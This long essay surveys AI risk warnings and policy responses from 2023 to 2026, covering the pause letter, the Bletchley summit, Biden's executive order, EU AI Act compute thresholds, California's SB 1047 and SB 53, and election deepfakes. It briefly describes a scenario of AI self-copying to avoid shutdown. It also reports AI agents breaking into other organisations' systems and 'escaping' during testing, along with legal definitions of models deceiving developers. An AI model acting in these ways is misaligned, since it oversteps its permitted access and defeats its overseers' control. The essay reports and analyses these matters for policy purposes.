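The scientists and executives who warned about AI in 2023 had no common plan, unlike the American health officials who in March 1976 gave President Ford one plan and about two weeks to accept it. Some wanted to halt the most advanced work, while others asked only that governments take the danger seriously. Governments chose measures that cost little and needed no new law. By early 2025, a new American president had cancelled the most important of these measures.

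### What the experts feared

Experts feared that AI models would help people with little training to make biological weapons, and would help attackers break into computer networks. They also feared that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

In May 2024, 25 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, described in the journal Science how people might lose control of AI. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they warned that a system pursuing a harmful goal could win people's trust, acquire resources and influence important decisions. It could also copy itself to servers around the world so that nobody could switch it off. They wanted governments to prepare for very powerful systems in the 2020s or 2030s.

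Nobody had seen an AI system do this, so the fear rested mostly on argument, but researchers could test whether AI would help people plan biological attacks. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told senators that within two or three years AI models might supply the steps that would-be attackers were missing. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the research institute RAND was already comparing what people could learn about bioweapons from language models with what they could find online. RAND reported in January 2024 that teams with a language model had not written significantly better attack plans than teams with only the internet.

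That result applied to the models of 2023, and Amodei had been talking about later ones. By 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices, which fits the timing he gave. But one of those companies was Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one.

### Two statements in 2023

The first warning to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable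 doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 29 March. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them, along with Elon Musk, who funded and advised the institute. Fortune (2023) adds the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

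The March 2023 letter's demand for proof of safety was a strong version of the precautionary principle. None of the leading laboratories paused. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Musk, who did, announced his own AI company that July. The biologists who called for a halt in 1974 had been more successful, partly because they led their field and were stopping their own experiments.

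Those three executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not.

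The May statement probably attracted more of the industry because it asked for much less. It did not mention a pause, a regulator or a law, so an official who agreed with it would still not know what to do. It also gave no date or probability. People often quoted a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction, which was the median answer in a survey of machine-learning researchers. That figure was a guess, as were the swine flu committee's private estimates, but officials could see it.

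### Britain: from a meeting to a summit

Sunak's government had planned to do little about AI. In a policy paper published on 29 March 2023, it promised a "pro-innovation approach" and no new regulator. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after the March letter.

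On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". The executives also agreed to work with a new government taskforce on AI safety, which had £100 million in initial funding. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had published an essay that April urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Another investor, Matt Clifford, represented Sunak in preparing an international summit. These executives and investors, and the researchers around them, resembled one of Haas's epistemic communities, except that some of them ran the companies that the government might need to restrain.

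Sunak announced the summit in June at the White House, days after the extinction statement. In a speech on 26 October he said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in an unlikely extreme case, humans might lose control of it. He told the public there was no cause for alarm yet. He also announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and would test new models, but he did not want to "rush to regulate".

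The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised research and cooperation but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

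The more practical results came from side agreements. Kinnard (2023), in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, reports that leading companies agreed to give governments deeper access to their models for testing before release. Bengio agreed to chair an international scientific report, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and governments planned further summits in South Korea and France. The delegates were less alarmed than the publicity suggested, and described current systems as "relatively easily controlled".

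Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, was more sympathetic, because a government that waits to understand a fast-moving technology can still change its mind. Testing was a sensible response to weak evidence, and it was more independent than the research on leaded petrol had been, since the government paid the testers. But the institute had no legal power to demand a model, so it could examine only what the companies chose to show it.

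### The Senate hearings

A US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI between May 2023 and September 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them by theme to look for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

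She found that both groups expected AI to bring enormous benefits and thought nobody could stop its development. They also tended to believe that American companies were building AI that would spread American values, which made strict regulation look unpatriotic.

Her examples show how a senator could restate a witness's claim with more certainty. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen" because the companies were in a gold rush.

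Leach argues that industry used these shared beliefs to narrow the range of laws that senators would consider, but her evidence for this is weaker. She writes that ten of 16 participants represented industry, but her own appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them under the technology industry alone. She reaches ten by including Bengio and Gary Marcus, two academics who had been asking for tougher rules. Influence also did not always run from industry to senators. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first.

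Some senators also wanted more than she suggests. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models. Altman had himself suggested licensing that May, although critics suspected that established companies would benefit. Congress never passed the plan.

Leach is more convincing on how little evidence senators demanded. Russell, one of the academics, told them that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion but did not explain at the hearing how he arrived at the figure. The witness list also supports her complaint about who was missing, since it includes trade associations for publishers and broadcasters but no trade union or civil rights group.

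### From promises to Executive Order 14110

While Congress held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. On 21 July 2023 they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to find ways to label content made by AI. Eight more companies joined in September. The Biden administration had no special power to enforce these promises.

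On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. It covered discrimination, jobs and privacy as well as national security. It also required agencies that fund biological research to help prevent people from using AI to make dangerous organisms.

It mainly required AI companies to report to the government. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about its plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The higher threshold was about five times outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it was meant for the next generation of models.

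To make companies comply with his executive order on AI, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law that helps presidents secure military supplies. The order did not let officials block a model's release, however bad the test results were. It was a fairly modest response to uncertain evidence, and it dealt with a real problem, since companies knew much more about their models than the government did.

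Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute during the week of the summit. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The institute had an annual budget of $10 million, which the researchers writing in Science compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. They wanted far better-funded regulators and strict requirements that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. Biden's order set a threshold for reporting but did not provide for stricter rules if the reports were alarming.

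### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many researchers thought governments were worrying about the wrong dangers. AI systems were already giving people false information, and some had treated applicants for jobs or loans unfairly. *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulating AI companies, and let a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly argued that AI's use of energy and water was harming the environment while people discussed imagined risks.

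The Bletchley guest list seemed to confirm these fears. Clifford said only 100 people could attend because the venue was small (Verdict, *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*). More than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" (Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, 2023). They objected that companies were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say. Harris's office got several civil society leaders invited, but most of the groups in London met separately at the British Library.

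Harris took up their argument in a speech at the American embassy. If an old man loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not "existential for him"?

Before the summit opened, Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, defended its focus by saying that Sunak did not want to duplicate work under way in other international forums. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives a more general defence, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He concludes that critics who want to set extinction aside must be extremely sure it won't happen, and he doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that sure. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks, because good regulation has to deal with both.

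Price's rule could justify worrying about almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough. He accepts this problem but says that expert estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. That is a good reason to study the danger and prepare for it, but it doesn't show which restrictions would help or whether their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks.

Other defenders doubted that the two causes were competing. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could also help prevent extinction. In response to the claim that extinction talk had brought in investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success drew in the money, and the rush to build more powerful systems then made people worry about extinction.

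Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024. Most were American, and the second experiment included some Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Those in the second rated how likely and how serious the harms would be, and those in the third rated all three.

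People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, but they did not consistently worry less about present harms. Participants in every group of the last and largest experiment thought bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. The paper's title is a little firmer than these mixed results justify, but the results give little support to the idea that readers can worry about only one thing at a time.

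Ministers may be different, because a summit has limited seats and a department has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to official agendas and funding. The two governments' actions suggest that the critics were partly right. Extinction talk did not stop Biden from covering discrimination and jobs in the same executive order as catastrophic risks. It can't have caused Britain's reluctance to regulate either, since the policy paper came out before Sunak took up the subject. But it did help set the Bletchley summit's agenda, and, as the critics said, this affected who was admitted.

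### The reversal of early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, calling the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Three days later, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to undo anything that obstructed American leadership in AI.

The critics of Biden's order had some reasonable arguments. Biden had used a law about military supplies to oversee a civilian industry without clear approval from Congress. Chinese companies were catching up, and on the day of the revocation one of them, DeepSeek, released a model that came close to the best American ones. No catastrophe had happened in the nearly two years since the extinction statement, although this was little evidence of whether the experts were right, because most of them had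 been talking about future systems. Trump described the old policy in his orders as an obstacle to innovation and offered no evidence that the dangers had shrunk. The reporting duty was the hardest part of Biden's order to call an overreaction, because it did not stop any company from building or selling anything.

The mood had changed in other countries too. In February 2025 France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned them against too much regulation. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did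 not deal properly with national security.

In some ways the Paris summit was what critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted. The guest list was much longer, and delegates spent more time on jobs and the environment. But the most powerful government there was hostile to regulation of any kind.

Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would still test models for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

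Much of the testing therefore survived, as did the companies' agreements to cooperate and Bengio's international report, which has become a regular assessment. Some American states later put Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their own laws. In both countries, the work on bias suffered more than the work on weapons. Critics in 2023 had feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms, but politicians who had little interest in either subject did more to cause that neglect.

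The American measures were easy to undo because they depended on whoever was president. Biden created the reporting duty by executive order, which let Trump end it with another. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a regulation to require regular reports, but never finalized it. If it had, Trump's officials would probably have needed a new round of public comment to repeal it. The companies' promises were not legally binding. No statute established the safety institute, so a cabinet secretary could rename it and change its priorities.

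The biologists' guidelines of 1976 were also easy to change, but officials loosened them as evidence came in. Biden's order set no review date and did not say what evidence would justify tightening or loosening it. The US government's duty to protect the ozone layer survived a similar change of government in 1981 because Congress had put it in a statute.

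## AI laws in the European Union and the American states

The European Union and several American states responded to the AI warnings with statutes, which are harder to undo than an executive order like Biden's. Legislators had to turn a forecast into a test that an official could apply before anyone was hurt. They based the test on how much computation a developer used to train a model, how much the training cost, and how many people the model might help to kill.

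### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules according to what people used AI for. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Chatbot providers had to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine, and most other software faced no new duties. These rules needed little forecasting, since some hiring and lending systems had already treated people unfairly.

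The draft of the EU's AI Act had no chapter for general-purpose models, such as language models that can write poems, software and legal letters. Legislators added one after generative AI spread, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, negotiators settled the new chapter in December 2023, and the Act became law the following summer.

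The strictest part of the chapter covers "systemic risk", which only the most capable models can pose. The definition includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society as a whole, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The words "reasonably foreseeable" let the Commission act before harm occurs, but experts can argue for years about what is foreseeable. Legislators therefore added a numerical threshold: under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations.

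The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In practice, a developer that contests the classification must show why its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable, but it then has to show why that model poses a systemic risk.

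### What a compute threshold measures

An operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, using text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials estimate the training computation C of a typical language model from its number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

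C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the computer works out how to correct it. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²²

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold. A model with 100 times as many parameters and twice as much text would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold. Developers can also estimate the operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

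The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, so the duties can begin before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities.

Training computation measures the resources used to build a model, and the relationship between those resources and the model's ability keeps changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for the training computation of leading models at about six months. At that rate, leading models use 64 times as much computation after three years, and a fixed threshold meant for a handful of models soon covers ordinary ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

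Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because a developer can now build a capable model with less computation. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the answers of a large one. The Commission's guidelines do not count the computation used to train the large model, so the small one may stay under the threshold.

Computation at run time weakens the threshold further. A model can produce a better answer if it reasons for longer or tries many times and keeps the best attempt. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per question. The second model would fall well below the European threshold. Developers have been moving toward using more computation per question since late 2024.

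*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. This would describe a model's abilities better than training computation alone, but it would be awkward as a legal test because run-time computation depends partly on what customers do with the model, which the developer cannot know before release. Even for training computation, regulators have to trust developers' figures because they have no independent way to check them.

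The Act's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary, and no new law is needed, much as the Montreal Protocol's members could speed up cuts to a listed chemical. But the article sets no date for a review. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to one, and the Act as amended that July kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

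A higher threshold would exempt many ordinary models from duties they probably don't need, but it would also exempt more of the small, capable ones, which the Commission would then have to find itself and designate one by one.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in August applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its list of "critical harms" was based on the experts' forecasts and included mass casualties from a biological weapon, at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and comparable damage by an AI system acting with little human oversight.

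Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's attorney general could have sued it for breaking the rules.

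Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. Its supporters pointed out that the leading companies had already promised to test their models, and that a start-up could not afford to train a $100 million model. Anthropic, which had asked for weaker provisions and got some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. They argued that Congress should make such rules, that nobody yet knew how to test for these harms, and that legislators should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology itself.

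The opponents' most persuasive argument was that the bill might discourage companies from releasing open models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. A developer can't foresee everything that strangers will do with its model. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but a cautious company might still have stopped publishing models that researchers and small firms relied on. If an open model could help someone make a weapon, though, this unpredictability would be a reason for more care before release, since nobody can recall a published model.

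Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that a small model might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give people a false sense of security. He also wanted rules that considered where people used AI.

The release of R1 in January 2025 supported his point about size. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a cheap model that did well on difficult problems by computing more at run time. But a gap in a law's coverage is usually a reason to widen the law. The point about where people use AI applies much better to hiring and lending than to weapons, because a model that can help design a virus is dangerous wherever someone uses it.

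### Prediction as evidence

Newsom asked three academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their working group published its findings in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, neither support nor oppose any bill. They argue that evidence for a policy can include predictions as well as harms that people have already observed. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they write, to know that it would do great damage. They draw on three historical comparisons:

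- **Tobacco.** Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette makers' own research agreed, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first American rule, in 1966, required one mild sentence on each packet, and weaker federal regulation overrode tougher state efforts.
- **Energy.** Oil companies' scientists were modelling global warming by the late 1960s, and ExxonMobil's later projections were 63% to 83% accurate. The companies told the public that the science was speculative.
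- **The internet.** Researchers had warned about weak security for years before 1988, when a student's program spread out of his control to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines. The weaknesses remained, and became much harder to fix once businesses had built on them.

The energy comparison best supports the argument that governments should trust predictions, because the scientists made their forecasts before most of the warming happened and the forecasts proved fairly accurate. The tobacco case instead supports requiring companies to disclose what they know, because smokers were already dying in the 1950s and researchers had counted the deaths. The bomb example is weaker still. Physicists could calculate an explosion from their measurements, but no one has a comparable theory for predicting how much training would let a model help a novice make a weapon.

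Some commenters on the draft complained that AI companies publish far more about the dangers of their products than cigarette makers ever did. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the motives may differ. The lack of a false alarm among their cases is a more serious gap. Besides the three comparisons, they discuss pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, all as successes. A governor who knew only these cases would conclude that early action is nearly always worthwhile, so a false alarm such as the swine flu programme would have been a useful addition.

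Newer tests of AI models made the forecast about biological weapons more plausible than it had been when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In one study, for example, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, although answering experts' questions is very different from making a virus.

Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend ways to get more evidence, such as published safety practices, whistleblower protection, outside testing and incident reporting. They would use a compute threshold only as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserve a closer look. This is close to the graduated response that Sunstein favours.

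### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It has been in effect since January 2026, although politicians in Washington have been arguing over whether federal law should override such state laws.

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping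 its developer's control.

A company chooses its own safeguards under SB 53, but breaks the law if it fails to follow its published plan. It must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must also send the office summaries of the risks it finds when its own staff use its models. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as well as its shutdown and audit requirements. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is not much for companies of this size.

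The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law, without the ban. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. This addresses the main weakness of a disclosure law, which is that a company can publish an excellent plan and ignore it without anyone but its employees knowing. The tobacco and energy cases support audits more strongly than disclosure alone, because those companies made many public statements that nobody could check against their private research.

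The European Commission noted in its 2025 guidelines, however, that outside testing of AI models was still developing and that evaluators might use inconsistent methods. An auditor without an agreed standard can confirm that a company followed its own plan, but not that the plan was good. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays them, a pressure that the government doctors who studied leaded petrol in 1925 did not face.

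### Europe's new powers

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a spokesman said it could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

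The first serious test of these powers came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October, and lawyers disputed whether the Act applied (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but do if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

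The research exemption makes sense if the danger begins when a company releases a model, but it fits poorly when a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. The Commission may still be able to act, because developers must notify it of the most advanced models while they are building them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

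### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. The law also moved the duties for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028. It came into force six days before the original 2 August deadline.

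Despite the delay, legislators kept nearly all of the AI Act's duties, although they could have repealed any they considered excessive. The delay is therefore little evidence that they thought the Act went too far. They also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent. The original Act did require too much where it duplicated existing safety law, and legislators conceded some duplication. The Council of the EU's text of the amending law allows officials to limit certain duties for products when existing safety law already gives equivalent protection.

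Poor planning explains more of the delay. The Act set broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and left the technical detail to standards that European standards bodies would write. It fixed a starting date without ensuring that the standards would be ready by then. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators said they delayed the duties because the standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with a final deadline. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty, but the same problem could recur if the standards are late again.

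In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main duties. The Commission refused that month, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The companies had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose AI, but those stayed on schedule, as the National Law Review notes. Lobbying probably succeeded where late standards gave officials a good reason to agree.

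The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether Europe overreacted to expert warnings. The EU postponed rules about hiring and lending, where there was already evidence of harm, and kept the rules about systemic risk, which rested mainly on forecasts. The delay leaves job applicants and borrowers at risk of unfair treatment by faulty systems.

### Named scenarios and general duties

A law can prescribe safeguards against a particular disaster, or it can require developers to disclose, report and submit to audits whatever form the harm takes. Most of these laws do some of each:

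| Law | Harm in its definitions | Safeguards it prescribes | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Harm from listed uses, such as hiring | Human oversight, data checks | Technical records, incident reports |
| EU, systemic risk | Any large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Protection from theft; developers choose the rest | Model tests, incident reports |
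| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks or AI acting alone | Shutdown, no release at unreasonable risk | Audits, incident reports |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | None beyond the developer's own plan | Published plans, incident reports |

SB 1047 depended most on forecasters correctly predicting the form of the harm. It would have required a shutdown switch, which is useful if a model runs out of control on its developer's computers but does nothing about a stolen copy. The EU's systemic-risk rules leave the most room for harms that nobody predicted. A voluntary code that explains how to comply with them names four risks (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) but also asks developers to look for others. The European Commission says most of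 the relevant developers have signed the code.

SB 53 requires very few safeguards, but it still depends on a forecast, because its definitions determine what a developer must report. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its own developer also counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model breaks into another company's network and copies its customer records, but injures nobody and does not deceive its developer, the developer might not have to report the break-in to California. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, so the same break-in would be more likely to count there.

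Bommasani and colleagues say one advantage of incident reporting is that regulators need not name every harm in advance. But they also recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports don't obscure the important ones, and widening it as reports come in. California followed their advice to start narrow. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. If developers start having kinds of incidents that the law doesn't list, legislators may have to learn about them from other sources.

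## Election deepfakes: an AI forecast whose date has passed

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made videos, images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. In 2023 and 2024, experts and officials warned that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. Unlike most of the warnings behind these laws, this one came with a date. Anyone can now check it, because those elections are over, as are the American midterms of November 2026.

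### The forecast for 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was making it worse. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a later review of such claims, quotes a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon".

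Some specialists were more careful. In a debate published that August, Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who studies faked images, wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the American election, but that nobody knew by how much (Farid and McIsaac (2024), *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). That forecast could hardly fail, since a few misled voters would confirm it. The forecast worth grading is the stronger one, that fakes would mislead enough people to matter to the result.

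Other experts had disagreed from the start. When Meta released a language model openly in 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that it would not cause a flood of misinformation. They argued that falsehoods were already easy to produce, and that AI did not make it easier to get people to see them, which was the hard part.

The best-known incident came in January 2024, when up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician in New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

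### State laws and the First Amendment

The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* reports that 20 states had laws on AI-made election misinformation by the 2024 election, 15 of them passed that year. Most required a label, but California, Minnesota and Texas banned some deceptive deepfakes. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had some such law by June 2026, but there was no federal one.

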